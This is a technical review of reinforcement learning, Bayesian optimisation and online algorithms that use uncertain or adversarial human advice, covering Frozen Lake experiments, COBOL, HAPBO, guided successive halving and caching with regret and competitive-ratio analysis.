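Dagenais and David (2025), in *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, give advice once, before learning starts, and vary how much weight it gets. They want reinforcement learning to help software engineers find long sequences of changes to a model of a system, for example to repair it. They test this on a small game called Frozen Lake, where each move counts as one such change. A vehicle crosses a 12 by 12 grid from one corner to the opposite one, and a fifth of the tiles are holes. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and nothing if it falls into a hole, which ends the attempt,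 or runs out of its 100 steps. A run has 10,000 attempts, so the total reward is the number of successes.

The adviser rates some of the tiles from −2 to +2. The method turns each rating into an opinion in subjective logic, an extension of probability that distinguishes uncertainty from disbelief. An opinion consists of belief b that the tile is good, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. A rating of +2 assigns all of the remaining 1 − u to b, −2 assigns it all to d, and 0 splits it equally between them.

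The vehicle begins by choosing each of its four moves with probability 1/4. The method then merges the opinion about a tile with the probability p of each move that leads onto it. Dagenais and David use a standard rule named belief constraint fusion. Because the initial probabilities carry no uncertainty of their own, the rule reduces to a simple formula for the odds p/(1 − p):

new odds = old odds · (1 − d) / (1 − b)

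A rating of −2 multiplies the odds of a move by u, a rating of +2 divides them by u, and a rating of 0 leaves them unchanged. In *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Dagenais and David (2024) give the example of a warning about a hole, with u = 0.5. The odds of stepping into the hole fall from 1/3 to 1/6, so the probability falls from 0.25 to 0.143. Rescaling the probabilities of the four moves to add up to 1 

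raises it to 0.16.

A higher u therefore means less trust in the advice. At u = 1, advice has no effect, and at u = 0, the vehicle never moves onto a tile rated −2. Dagenais and David set u before each run, whereas some algorithms for designing experiments adjust their trust in the expert to the data.

### What uncertain advice earned

Two of the advisers, which Dagenais and David call oracles, were programs with a complete map. One rated every tile and the other rated only the holes and the goal, about 20% of the tiles. The third adviser was one of the authors, who also knew the whole map and rated either 10% of the tiles (about 14) or 5% (about 7). The figures are averages over 30 runs. The last column, calculated from the formula above, gives the initial probability of stepping into a neighbouring hole if the adviser warned about it and rated no other neighbouring tile.

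| Uncertainty u | Oracle, all tiles | Oracle, holes and goal | Human, 10% of tiles | Human, 5% of tiles | Probability of stepping into the hole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 9,900 | 9,915 | 9,768 | 8,051 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 9,686 | 8,949 | 8,538 | 5,288 | 8% |
| 0.4 | 7,974 | 5,216 | 6,121 | 2,135 | 14% |
| 0.6 | 5,094 | 2,178 | 3,489 | 2,247 | 18% |
| 0.8 | 1,503 | 524 | 1,126 | 1,109 | 22% |

Without advice, the vehicle reached the goal 698 times on average, so its regret against a vehicle that always succeeds was 9,302. Full advice at u = 0 reduced the regret to 100, and 14 ratings from a person reduced it to 232. As u rises, the same ratings have less effect. At u = 0.8, a warning lowers the probability of stepping into a hole only from 25% to 22%, and most of the benefit is gone.

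The ratings are equally accurate at every level of u and only their weight changes, so the experiment measures how much worse the learner does when it trusts good advice too little. Seraj and colleagues, by contrast, made the advice less accurate while their learner kept accepting every recommendation.

One score, 524 for the oracle that rated the holes and the goal, is below the score without advice. This is weak evidence of harm because the difference totals about 5,200 successes over 30 runs, and a single good run can contribute more than that. In earlier experiments by Dagenais and David with the same method and grid size, the same kind of oracle scored 878 at u = 0.8, compared with 607 without advice.

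Dagenais and David report that advice makes no statistically significant difference at u = 0.6 or above. This can't be right at u = 0.6 for the oracle that rated every tile. Scores must lie between 0 and 10,000, and even if the 30 runs varied as much as this range allows, the difference between 5,094 and 698 would be more than four standard errors. At u = 0.8, the claim is plausible for all the advisers.

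### When more advice does more harm

At u = 0.8, the oracle that rated every tile had the highest score and the one that rated 20% of them had the lowest, so more advice did not always do more harm. The kind of advice may matter more than the amount. The 20% oracle warned about nearly 30 holes and recommended only the goal, so it hardly helped the vehicle find a route. The oracle that rated every tile also marked safe tiles along the way, and the human could choose the most useful tiles to rate.

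Dagenais and David suggest that uncertain advisers should give less advice, because when u was 0.6 or higher, rating 10% of the tiles was not significantly better than rating 5%. This is a reason to save an adviser's time, but it doesn't show that the extra ratings did harm.

More advice can do harm when some of it is wrong. Suppose there is only one safe route, which takes 22 moves, and an adviser wrongly rates one safe tile in ten as −2. If the adviser rates every tile and the errors are independent, the probability that no tile on the route gets a wrong warning is 0.9²², or about 10%. If the adviser rates only a random tenth of the tiles, the probability is 0.99²², or about 80%. At u = 0, a single wrong warning blocks the route permanently, because the vehicle never enters the tile and so can't discover the mistake. Its regret then grows linearly with the number of attempts.

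With u = 0.2, the vehicle would at first step onto the tile 8% of the time instead of 25%, so it could still find the route but might need many more attempts. The method also allows several advisers and merges their opinions one after another, as if each were new evidence. If three advisers make the same mistake at u = 0.2, the probability falls to about 0.4%, which makes the error harder to correct than if only one adviser had made it.

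The human results provide little evidence of how often such errors occur. The adviser knew the whole map and understood the method, so serious mistakes were unlikely. Repeating the experiment 30 times averages out randomness in the learning algorithm, but the results still come from only one adviser. At u = 0.4, the person who rated 10% of the tiles outscored the oracle that rated 20%, by 6,121 to 5,216. This shows that a few well-chosen ratings can help more than many warnings, but not that people in general choose well.

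The earlier study by Dagenais and David also tested pairs of human advisers who each rated 10% of the tiles and had only partial knowledge. The value of u increased with the distance between the adviser's position and the tile. The vehicle succeeded 7,552 times with one adviser at the start and the other at the goal, and 4,925 times with the advisers in the other two corners. Varying u with distance is more realistic, because people often know best what is close to them. But the formula sets u from distance alone, and Dagenais and David did not measure whether the advisers' ratings were less accurate for distant tiles.

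## Battery design with experts who accept or reject proposals

Dagenais and David's vehicle could attempt its route 10,000 times in one run. A battery laboratory needs at least a week to build and test one prototype cell, so it can test only about 50 a year if it runs the tests one at a time. A specialist's opinion about which mixture to try next can therefore save or waste months of work.

Bayesian optimisation is a standard method for choosing such tests. A statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, uses the tests so far to predict a mean and a standard deviation for the result of every possible design. The standard deviation is small near designs already tested and large far from them. The learner uses these predictions to choose the next test, updates the model with the result, and repeats. One common way to choose is to apply the upper confidence bound rule to a continuous range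 of designs. To minimise a loss, the learner picks the design with the lowest plausible loss.

The tutorial *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes a simple way to involve experts, which is to let them override or reject any proposal. But if an expert wrongly rejected the best design every time, the learner would never test it, and regret would grow linearly. *Principled Bayesian Optimisation in Collaboration with Human Experts* (Xu, Adachi and colleagues, 2024) presents COBOL, an algorithm that lets experts reject proposals without letting them permanently block the best design.

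### The expert's view and the two candidates

COBOL shows the expert a proposed design, and the expert labels it "accept" or "reject". The algorithm keeps one model of the loss, a Gaussian process, and another of the expert. The second model assumes that the expert has a fixed view g of all designs, unknown to the learner, and rejects design x with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−g(x)))

At g = 0 the expert rejects half the time, at g = 2 about 88% of the time, and at g = −2 about 12%. COBOL assumes no relationship between g and the true loss, so unlike Su and colleagues' algorithm, it doesn't need to know the expert's rationality number. It only has to predict the expert's answers, not whether the expert is right. It keeps every reasonably smooth function that fits the labels almost as well as the best-fitting one, and uses these functions to find the lowest and highest plausible values of g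 for each design.

Each round runs as follows:

1. The learner finds an advised candidate, the design that minimises the lowest plausible loss plus λ times the lowest plausible value of g.
2. It finds an unadvised candidate, which minimises the lowest plausible loss alone.
3. It applies two checks to the advised candidate. If either fails, it tests the unadvised candidate without asking anyone.
4. If both checks pass but the learner can't yet predict the expert's opinion of the advised candidate closely enough, it asks for a label. If the expert rejects the candidate, the learner updates its model of the expert and starts a new round without running a test.
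5. If the expert accepts, or if the learner didn't need to ask, it tests the advised candidate.

The number λ starts at 1. It rises when even the lowest plausible value of g is above zero, which means that the expert would probably reject the advised candidate, and it falls when that value is below zero. A higher λ steers later candidates towards designs the expert likes. But λ doesn't measure the expert's reliability, so it can rise and give a mistaken view more weight when the tests point to a region that the expert wrongly dislikes. Xu and colleagues note that their guarantee doesn't depend on λ, because the checks provide the protection.

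Rejecting a design also doesn't reliably prevent the learner from testing it. The learner never shows the expert the unadvised candidate, and it may even test a design that it predicts the expert would reject. A laboratory that wants an expert to prevent accidents, such as a mixture catching fire, would have to add a separate veto.

### What an advised candidate must pass

The first check tests whether the advised candidate could still be the best design. Suppose one design has a loss between 0.2 and 0.4, and no other design has a lower upper limit. An advised candidate with a loss between 0.3 and 0.9 passes because its loss could be below 0.4, while one with a loss between 0.5 and 0.9 fails.

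The second check tests whether the learner would find out enough. It passes if the unadvised candidate's confidence width is at most η times the advised candidate's. COBOL's trust parameter, η, is at least 1 and defaults to 3.

Suppose an expert keeps favouring one poor design, and the noise in a single test has the same variance as the learner's initial uncertainty. After n tests, the design's confidence width is 1/√(n + 1) of its initial value. If η is 3 and the unadvised candidate lies in a region the learner has never explored, the check fails after nine tests, because the width is then 0.32 of its initial value and three times 0.32 is less than 1. The expert can therefore get at most nine tests of the poor design before the learner turns to the unexplored region, or 100 if η is 10. Although η stays fixed, trust adjusts to the data, because each test of a design the expert favours makes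 the check harder to pass next time.

### The no-harm guarantee

The two checks limit the regret of every advised test. The true loss of the advised candidate is at most one confidence width above its lowest plausible loss. By the first check, that lowest plausible loss is no higher than the highest plausible loss of the unadvised candidate, which in turn is one width above the unadvised candidate's lowest plausible loss. No design has a lower plausible loss than the unadvised candidate, so this last value is at most the true loss of the best design. The regret of the test is therefore at most

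width of the advised candidate + width of the unadvised candidate

Because of the second check, this is at most 1 + η times the width of the advised candidate. When the unadvised candidate is tested, the regret is at most that candidate's width.

As with UCB1, the widths shrink as results arrive. Their sum gives a regret bound of order γ√n after n tests, where γ, the maximum information gain, measures how much n tests could reveal about the loss. The expert's view g does not appear in this bound. The no-harm guarantee is that, even if the expert is hostile, the bound has the same order as the bound for a learner without advice. The bound is sublinear for the commonly used functions that Xu and colleagues analyse, provided they are smooth enough. Simple regret then goes to zero, because the best design tested so far is at least as good as the average one.

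Trusting the expert weakens the learner's guarantee by a constant factor. Xu and colleagues give this factor as (2 + η)/4 relative to the usual method, or 1.25 at the default η of 3. This looks too low, because at η = 1 the factor would be 0.75, and a learner that followed hostile advice would have a better guarantee than one that ignored it. The last step of their proof has 2(2 + η) where a learner without advice has 2, which makes the factor 5 at η = 3. Bounding each kind of test separately, as above, reduces it to 4.

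These factors don't change the rate, but they matter a great deal in a single project. If regret grows as √n, a learner with 1.25 times the regret needs about 1.6 times as many tests to reach the same average regret, so a 20-week project would take about 31 weeks. With 4 times the regret, it would take 320 weeks. These delays are upper limits, but the guarantee allows them.

The theorem is also of little use for short runs. For a design with three variables and the type of smooth function used in the experiments, the bound is of order √n·(log n)⁴, where n is the number of tests. If we ignore constants, this is larger than n until about 200 billion tests. The same is true of the bound without advice, so the theorem compares the two learners only in a limit that no laboratory reaches. It also holds only with high probability, and only if the model's range of plausible losses contains the true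 ones.

### When the questions stop

The second half of the theorem limits the number of questions. The learner asks only when the range of plausible values of g is wider than a threshold, and each label narrows the range for similar designs. The sum of the widths grows more slowly than the number of questions, so questions must become rare. Xu and colleagues call this the handover guarantee because the learner eventually works without the expert.

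An expert who labels at random doesn't prevent the handover in COBOL, because COBOL learns the expert's judgments instead of the rewards, and it can learn that the expert rejects any given proposal half the time. The same expert should keep Su and colleagues' action-only learner asking forever.

If g is linear, the bound on the number of questions in T rounds is of order (log T)³, or about 780 for 10,000 rounds if we ignore constants. For the smooth functions used in the experiments, with d design variables, the bound is of order (log T)³⁽ᵈ⁺¹⁾. This grows more slowly than T, but with three variables it is about 370 billion for 10,000 rounds and falls below T only after about 10²⁰ rounds. For the Matérn family, which includes rougher functions, the bound with three variables grows more slowly than T only if the smoothness parameter exceeds about 10.7, while practitioners commonly use 2.5.

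In the experiments, the questions stopped much earlier than this theory can explain. The default threshold was 0.1, although the appendix lists it as 0.00001. Near even odds, a difference of 0.1 in g changes the probability of rejection by 2.5 percentage points. An ordinary 95% confidence interval 2.5 points wide would require about 6,000 labels of similar designs.

The reason is that the algorithm in the experiments rules out possible views far more readily than the proof allows. It keeps a view only if its log-likelihood is within a margin of the best. With ten labels and the initial settings, the formula in the proof gives a margin above 55, but the log-likelihoods of permitted views can differ by at most 10, so the learner would rule out nothing. The experiments instead started with a margin of 0.01 and adjusted it to the data. The early handover is therefore an experimental result, not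 a consequence of the theorem. The no-harm guarantee is unaffected because its proof uses only the model of the loss.

### Why good advice comes without a guarantee

The theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement from a good expert. Xu and colleagues explain this with the example of a specialist who knows roughly where the best designs are but can't rank the designs inside that region. The specialist's advice saves many early tests but doesn't help with the search inside the region, which determines the long-run rate. The usual method without advice is also already close to the best possible rate, so there is little room for improvement.

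Xu and colleagues also give a second algorithm, which guarantees an improvement when the expert is helpful. It considers only designs that the expert might accept. Its regret bound shrinks roughly in proportion to the share of the design space that remains, so an expert who rules out nine tenths of the space cuts the bound to about a tenth. But the proof works only if the best design is among those that remain. Otherwise regret is linear, as with a simple veto. They argue that there may be a trade-off between guaranteed speed and guaranteed robustness, and they chose robustness for COBOL.

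### Simulated experts from accurate to adversarial

To test robustness, they used the four-dimensional Ackley function, a standard problem with many shallow dips around one deep one. They simulated the expert's opinion by rescaling the true loss to run from −3 to 3 and multiplying it by an accuracy number a. A negative a reverses the expert's opinions. The learner started with three random tests and ten labels, and they ran every setting ten times. The acceptance rates follow from the formula for rejections.

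| Accuracy a | Accepts the best design | Accepts the worst design | Speed compared with no advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.8% | 0.2% | Fastest |
| 1 | 95% | 5% | Faster |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | About the same |
| −1 | 5% | 95% | About the same |
| −2 | 0.2% | 99.8% | About the same |

The number of questions levelled off. Changing η, the initial λ or the question threshold usually affected the results less than the variation between runs did, so the expert's accuracy mattered more than these settings.

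In longer runs with the most hostile expert, Xu and colleagues raised η from 3 to 5, 10 and 100. In every case, the learner eventually reached the same regret as without advice, and the curves for 10 and 100 were almost identical. The first check probably explains this. Even at η = 100, where the second check hardly ever fails, the first still makes the learner drop a design once it has enough evidence that another is better.

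These simulated adversaries recommend what an honest expert would reject, and obviously bad designs fail the first check quickly. A cleverer adversary would do more harm by favouring designs that barely pass both checks.

On five standard test functions, COBOL with a = 1 also did better than random tests, the usual method without advice, and tests drawn directly from the simulated expert's opinions. The tests drawn from opinions did better than random tests but not always better than the usual method. On the function with the most variables (five), the number of questions had not levelled off by the end.

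### Four specialists and four electrolytes

Xu and colleagues then recruited four specialists with postdoctoral-level knowledge of lithium-ion batteries. The task was to maximize the conductivity of an electrolyte, the material that carries ions between a battery's electrodes. High conductivity is essential for fast charging. Each problem had three variables, such as the concentration of a salt and the ratio of two solvents. The conductivities came from functions fitted to published measurements, with random noise added, rather than from new experiments.

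Two of the problems were familiar. One was a standard mixture of carbonate solvents, and the other replaced one of those solvents with methyl acetate, which none of the specialists knew. The other two problems involved new classes of material. One was a polymer containing ceramic nanoparticles, and the other was an ionic liquid, a salt that is liquid without a solvent.

| Electrolyte | What the specialists expected | How this compared with the data | COBOL against optimisation without advice |
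|---|---|---|---|
| Standard carbonates | Best near 30% ethylene carbonate and 1 mole of salt per litre | Useful for two of the three variables | Better |
| With methyl acetate | Best near 1.5 moles of salt per litre | Best at 1.35 | Better |
| Polymer with nanoparticles | More ceramic is always better, medium particles are best | A medium amount of ceramic and the smallest particles were best | About equal |
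| Ionic liquid | Conductivity changes steadily with each ingredient | Intermediate mixtures were best, with two separate peaks for one salt | About equal |

The specialists also chose tests without an algorithm. For the methyl acetate mixture, their choices were better than those of Bayesian optimisation without advice, but for the two new materials they were worse than random tests.

Most of the specialists made the same mistake on the polymer, so their errors were not random. They knew that small particles can clump together and block the ions, and they expected this to make very small particles worse. But the published samples had been thoroughly mixed, which prevented it. Clumping mattered for the amount of ceramic instead.

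COBOL also did better than three earlier methods on the two familiar problems. On the new materials, the two methods that rely most on experts did poorly at finding good mixtures. COBOL did about as well there as optimisation without advice, as did the third method, in which the expert and the algorithm take turns regardless of the advice's quality. The earlier methods fix their level of trust before the run, so each suited either the familiar or the new materials, while COBOL worked well on both. COBOL also stopped asking the expert about halfway through, whereas the others needed the expert until the end.

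However, the specialists gave all their labels before the optimisation began. Each labelled 50 random designs for each problem, and Xu and colleagues fitted a model to these labels and used its predictions as the specialist's replies to COBOL's questions. This let them compare all the methods fairly without taking up more of the specialists' time. But the fitted model is of the same kind that COBOL uses to represent an expert, so the replies were sure to suit the algorithm. A real specialist might tire, become more careful as the designs improve, or change their mind after seeing a result. With only four people, the results are also noisier than those for the simulated experts.

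The experiment therefore shows that COBOL can use real opinions, good or bad, if they stay the same throughout. In a laboratory, the time spent on labeling would hardly matter, since the specialists took between a few seconds and several minutes per label, while a prototype takes at least a week.

Xu and colleagues made a first attempt to allow for changing opinions. In a simulation with an expert who became more accurate over time, the learner kept only the five most recent labels. It found good designs slightly faster at first, but it queried the expert far more often, because discarding old labels raised its uncertainty about the expert again.

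### No-harm claims in later work

Two works from 2026 use the idea of harmless advice in a different sense. One of them, *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications*, explicitly limits the term "no-harm" to long-run behaviour. Its method fades out the expert's preferences on a schedule, so the advice eventually has no effect, but the guarantee does not limit how much harm bad advice can do before then.

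In *Provably Reduced Sample Cost in Prior-Guided Hyperparameter Optimization*, Hennig, Brandt and colleagues (2026) limit how much training a run needs instead of its regret. They study how to choose the settings for training a machine learning model, such as how fast it learns. Successive halving, a standard method, trains many candidates briefly, drops the worse half, trains the rest for longer, and repeats until one remains. In their version, an expert first guesses how well each candidate will perform, and the algorithm stops early once the guesses and results together identify a winner.

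The budget needed to identify the best candidate is proportional to

log(2R(K/2 − 1)/δ) − (lead in the guesses) · (lead in performance) / (2s²)

where K is the number of candidates, R the number of halving rounds, δ the permitted probability of error and s the uncertainty of the guesses. With 256 candidates, eight rounds and δ = 0.05, the first term is 10.6. Suppose s is 0.05 and the best candidate performs 0.1 better than its closest rival. If the expert also guesses it to be 0.5 better, the second term is 10 and the required budget falls by 94%. If the expert guesses it to be 0.5 worse, the budget nearly doubles. But the algorithm never spends more than ordinary successive halving would, so a bad guess can only cancel the saving.

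This seems to provide both the speed and the robustness that Xu and colleagues thought might be incompatible. In Hennig and colleagues' experiments, guesses that ranked the candidates correctly cut the budget from 1,150 evaluations to 256 on an artificial problem and by about 35% on a collection of real training records. Guesses that ranked them in reverse caused no significant loss. Hennig and colleagues computed all these guesses from the true results rather than collecting them from people.

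The cap limits the budget used, but it doesn't ensure that the run finds a good candidate. The formula refers to the best candidate, but the algorithm doesn't know which one that is, so it uses the current leader. If the leader is a poor candidate that the expert rates highly, the wrong guess counts as evidence in its favour, and the run can stop too soon. On the real training records, reversed guesses sometimes ended the run early. When Hennig and colleagues added their stopping rule to Hyperband, which runs successive halving several times with different numbers of candidates, the share of runs that found a nearly optimal candidate fell to about 12% with reversed guesses. The shares for all other kinds of guesses, including uninformative ones, were similar to one another.

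## Trust fixed before the run starts

A learner can choose how much to trust the expert before the first test and keep that level throughout. This is simpler than COBOL, which drops a design the expert favours once the tests show that another is better. With fixed trust, the learner needs no further answers from the expert and no rule for detecting bad advice, but it can't correct misplaced trust.

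### A belief that multiplies the score

*HAPBO* (Giroux, Guay Hottin and Bonizzato, 2026) uses fixed trust in Bayesian optimisation. A person, a language model or both describe once, before the run, where good designs are likely to be. In one task, the learner looked for the electrode that best stimulates a rat's motor cortex, and an expert gave one sentence on which row and columns of the electrode array usually work best. A language model translates these descriptions into a fixed vocabulary of shapes, such as peaks, trends and regions to avoid. A program then turns these into a belief score p(x) between 0 and 1 for every design x.

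The program also computes the trust parameter a by multiplying a number for the stated confidence by a number for the source. Very high confidence counts as 0.9 and medium confidence as 0.5. A person's own statement counts as 1 and a language model's knowledge of the field as 0.65. Most of the experiments used medium-confidence beliefs from a language model, so a was 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.325. The program keeps a between 0.1 and 0.9. The rule doesn't take accuracy into account, so an expert who is very sure and completely wrong receives the maximum trust.

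The rest is ordinary Bayesian optimisation with one change. The usual method gives each design a score, such as its expected improvement, which is the average amount by which the design should beat the best result so far, counting a worse result as zero. HAPBO multiplies this score by

M(x) = (1 − a) + a·p(x)

and tests the design with the highest product. The multiplier lies between 1 − a and 1. Because a is at most 0.9, it never falls below 0.1, so a design with a positive score keeps a positive score however bad the expert thinks it is. If the learner multiplied by p(x) alone, a belief score of 0 would exclude the design for good.

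The cap also limits how far the belief can distort a choice. Suppose design A has an expected improvement of 0.30 and a belief score of 0, while design B has an expected improvement of 0.04 and a belief score of 1. At a = 0.9 the products are 0.03 and 0.04, so the learner tests B. If B's expected improvement were below 0.03, the learner would test A. Multiplication at this trust leaves every design with at least a tenth of its usual score and never raises a score. The learner tests the design with the largest product, so that design's usual score is always at least a tenth of the highest. At a trust of 0.325, the minimum is 67.5% of the highest.

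### The price of misplaced trust

A factor of 10 in each choice can still add up to a large loss. Suppose a learner uses the upper confidence bound rule, gets noisy results and can test the same option repeatedly. Let f\* be the average reward of the best option, p\* its belief score and M\* its multiplier. Rewards must be measured from a level that makes f\* nonnegative, because adding a constant to every reward would change the products and so the choices.

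In each round the learner picks the option x with the largest product U(x)·M(x), where U(x) is the highest plausible value of x. If all true values lie within their plausible ranges, three facts limit the loss:

1. The product for x is at least as large as the product for the best option, which is at least f\*·M\*.
2. M(x) is at most 1, so U(x) alone is also at least f\*·M\*.
3. The true value of x is at most one confidence width below U(x).

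The regret of the round is therefore at most f\*·(1 − M\*) plus one confidence width. Since 1 − M\* equals a·(1 − p\*), the total over T rounds is at most

a·(1 − p\*)·f\*·T + the sum of the confidence widths

The second term is the usual bound without advice. For N options it is of order √(NT)·log T, which is sublinear. The first term is the loss from misplaced trust, and with fixed trust it grows linearly unless p\* is 1.

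Giroux and colleagues prove a looser bound, with 1/M\* − 1 in place of 1 − M\* and a second term up to 10 times as large. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an expert gives the best option a belief score of 0 at a trust of 0.9, their first term allows a loss of 9·f\* per round, although no learner could lose more than f\*. The first term in the bound above allows 0.9·f\*.

Both versions depend on the belief only through its value at the best option. If that option has a belief score of 1, its multiplier is 1, and no other option can have a higher one. If an expert wrongly praises ten poor designs, they get at most the same multiplier as the best design, and the tests then separate them as usual. Underrating poor designs does no harm, because the learner just tests them less often. But if the expert marks down the best design, every other design gains an advantage that more data can't remove.

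Giroux and colleagues show that the linear loss can occur, using an example with one option worth 1 and another worth 0.5. The expert gives the better option a belief score of 0 and the worse one a score of 1. At a trust of 0.9, these scores produce a multiplier of 0.1 for the better option and 1 for the worse one. Once the learner knows both values well, it compares 0.1 with 0.5 and picks the worse option. It returns to the better option only when that option's highest plausible value exceeds 5, which happens in at most order log T of the T rounds. The learner therefore loses about 500 in 1,000 rounds and 5,000 in 10,000, even though its estimates of both options may be accurate.

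If the worse option were worth 0.11, the learner would lose 0.89 in almost every round, close to the 0.9 that the tighter bound allows. Lower trust limits the loss. At a trust of 0.325, the same hostile belief gives the better option a multiplier of 0.675. This exceeds 0.5, so the learner settles on the better option. A learner with trust a can settle on a worse option only if that option is worth at least 1 − a times as much as the best one.

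### Letting trust fade

The linear term disappears if trust falls over time. Suppose the trust in round t is 1/t, capped at 0.9. With a belief score of 0 for the best option and f\* = 1, the loss from misplaced trust is at most 0.9 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T. This sum grows as log T, reaching 7.4 after 1,000 rounds and 9.7 after 10,000, compared with 900 and 9,000 for a fixed trust of 0.9. In the example with two options, trust is below 0.5 from the third round on, so the belief can no longer make the learner settle on the worse option.

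Giroux and colleagues prove this result, but they still keep trust fixed. They expect campaigns of 8 to 30 trials, which people judge by the best design found, not by losses on the other trials. Simple regret measures how far the best option tried so far falls short of the best available. Testing the best option once brings simple regret to zero permanently, so this can happen even when cumulative regret grows linearly.

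With the two options, the better one's highest plausible value slowly rises as long as the learner avoids it, and eventually the learner tries it. Simple regret is then zero, although the learner keeps losing 0.5 in almost every round. With noisy results, the learner may also fail to recognise the best option it has tested.

The learner can take far longer than a campaign to try the better option. Suppose its initial uncertainty about each option has a standard deviation of 1. By a rough calculation with a standard confidence schedule, it first tries the better option around round 180 if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and around round 2,400 if the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A better argument for fixed trust in short campaigns is that fading trust also wastes good advice. Under the 1/t schedule, trust falls to 0.1 by the tenth trial, so an accurate belief would hardly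 influence the rest of a 30-trial campaign.

Giroux and colleagues also bound simple regret itself. If results have no noise and the learner uses expected improvement, a belief multiplies the usual bound by at most 1/(1 − a(1 − p\*)), which never exceeds 10. Even a hostile belief therefore leaves the rate of convergence unchanged. But for the smooth functions they use, with d design variables, the bound falls only as n to the power −1/d after n tests, ignoring logarithms. With three variables, making up for a factor of 10 takes 1,000 times as many tests. At a trust of 0.325, the factor is at most 1.48, and making up for it takes about 3.3 times as many tests.

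### Results with faithful and hostile beliefs

In the main experiment, the learner chose settings for machine learning models in 40 tasks, with 16 trials per task. A language model produced the beliefs without human help. Final simple regret, measured in validation error, averaged 0.0026, compared with 0.0092 for the same method without a belief. More than two thirds of this gain came from random forests, one of the five types of model, where the belief lowered simple regret from 0.0243 to 0.0015. The belief brought no gain for two other types.

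In the electrode task, which had 12 trials, a language model's belief alone didn't help. When the model also received the expert's sentence, the learner needed fewer than half the trials to match the final result of the search without a belief. The expert supplied specialised knowledge that the language model lacked.

For the hostile condition, Giroux and colleagues placed the peak of the belief on the worst setting in each of the 40 tasks. The learner did badly at first but recovered faster than all but one of the rival methods given the same misleading description. Giroux and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading belief can leave the learner worse off than no belief when there are few trials.

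They also repeated the 40 tasks at fixed trust levels from 0.1 to 0.9. Every level cut final regret by about 55% when the beliefs were faithful, but final regret rose with trust when they were misleading. On these tasks, trust above 0.1 added risk and no clear benefit, though Giroux and colleagues expect that higher trust may help on other problems.

A test on four mathematical functions shows that beliefs about options other than the best one matter in practice. The language model received a formula whose correlation with the true function was about 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1, and the advantage over a search without a belief shrank as the correlation fell. The average belief score at the true optimum was 0.50 for the most accurate formula and 0.62 for the middling one, so the middling formula should have been safer according to the worst-case bound. An accurate picture of the whole function evidently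 speeds up the search, which the bound doesn't capture.

Translating good advice into shapes can also make it misleading. For one of the four functions, the formula had a correlation of 0.9 with the truth, but the true optimum received a belief score of 0.00, the worst possible.

### A coin that decides whether to follow

Under HAPBO, a belief shifts every choice a little. Another way to fix trust is to follow some pieces of advice completely and ignore the rest. *Online Algorithms with Unreliable Guidance* (Dallot, Emek and colleagues, 2026) studies this method for online algorithms, which must answer each request before the next arrives. Advice in this field usually comes from machine predictions, although *Consistency–Robustness Tradeoffs for Online Bipartite Allocation with Multiple Stages* (Lindermayr, Megow and Paul, 2026) also lists plans made by experts as a source.

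Theorists judge such algorithms by the competitive ratio, which is the algorithm's cost divided by the lowest cost possible with all requests known in advance. An algorithm with a ratio of 2 costs at most twice that minimum, apart from a constant, but it can still have linear regret against the minimum if the minimum keeps growing. This benchmark is very strict, however, because it assumes knowledge of future requests.

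The consistency of an algorithm that uses predictions is its ratio when all the predictions are right, and its robustness is its ratio when they are as bad as possible. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a trust parameter typically trades one for the other. The designer must choose this parameter before seeing the rest of the requests, and without knowing how wrong the predictions are.

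In Dallot and colleagues' model, each piece of guidance suggests an answer to the current request. With probability e, independently each time, an adversary replaces good guidance with the most harmful suggestion. Their drop-or-trust-blindly method makes a new random choice for each request. With probability τ, the trust parameter, it follows the guidance if the suggested answer is permissible. In all other cases, it does what it would have done without guidance.

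One application of the method is caching. A computer keeps k pages of data in a small, fast memory. When a program requests a page that isn't there, the computer must fetch it, which counts as a loss of 1, and remove another page if the memory is full. A classic algorithm marks each page the program requests and removes a random unmarked page when it needs space. After the program has requested k different pages, the algorithm erases the marks and starts a new phase. Good guidance identifies the unmarked page that the program will need last.

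If C of the k pages requested in a phase were not in memory at the start, then C of the pages in memory are not needed during that phase and should be removed. Each removal picks one of them with probability at least τ(1 − e), because this happens whenever the algorithm follows the guidance and the guidance is good. Removing all of them, after which the fetching stops, therefore takes at most C/(τ(1 − e)) removals on average. Even an algorithm with full knowledge of the future makes at least C/2 fetches per phase on average, so the ratio is at most 2/(τ(1 − e)).

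When guidance is bad, the algorithm removes a page that the program soon needs again. Fetching it back forces another removal, which may also be wrong. The coin limits such chains because it makes the algorithm sometimes ignore the guidance. Dallot and colleagues show that the ratio is then at most 2Hₖ/(1 − τe), where Hₖ is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. It also never exceeds k.

For a memory of 100 pages, the bound without guidance is 10.4. With guidance it becomes:

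| Trust τ | No guidance corrupted | 10% corrupted | 50% corrupted | All corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.4 | 10.5 | 10.9 | 11.5 |
| 0.25 | 8.0 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.8 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 20.7 |
| 0.75 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 41.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 4.4 | 100 |

The column without corruption shows the consistency, and the last column shows the robustness. At τ = 0.5, guidance improves the bound until about 61% of the guidance is corrupted. At τ = 0.9, the threshold is about 79%. Mostly bad guidance can still help because a wrong removal causes only one extra fetch, and the algorithm gets another chance at the next removal. High trust is dangerous only if nearly all the guidance may fail at once.

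A person's errors are more likely to come in runs than independent coin tosses are, because an expert with a mistaken belief is wrong every time the belief applies. Dallot and colleagues' guarantee partly covers this case, because it holds for every stretch of requests, up to an additive constant. In a stretch where all the advice is bad, the last column applies. Their model counts only how often guidance is bad, not how bad it is, which they list as a limitation.

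Gupta, Panigrahi and colleagues (2022) had earlier shown in *Augmenting Online Algorithms with ε-Accurate Predictions* that caching can achieve a ratio of order log(1/ε) when each prediction is right with probability at least ε. When most predictions are bad, this is much better than a bound that grows as 1/ε. Dallot and colleagues object that, in models with a constant error rate, an algorithm can gain by estimating that rate from a sample, and that the estimate misleads the algorithm if the rate later changes.

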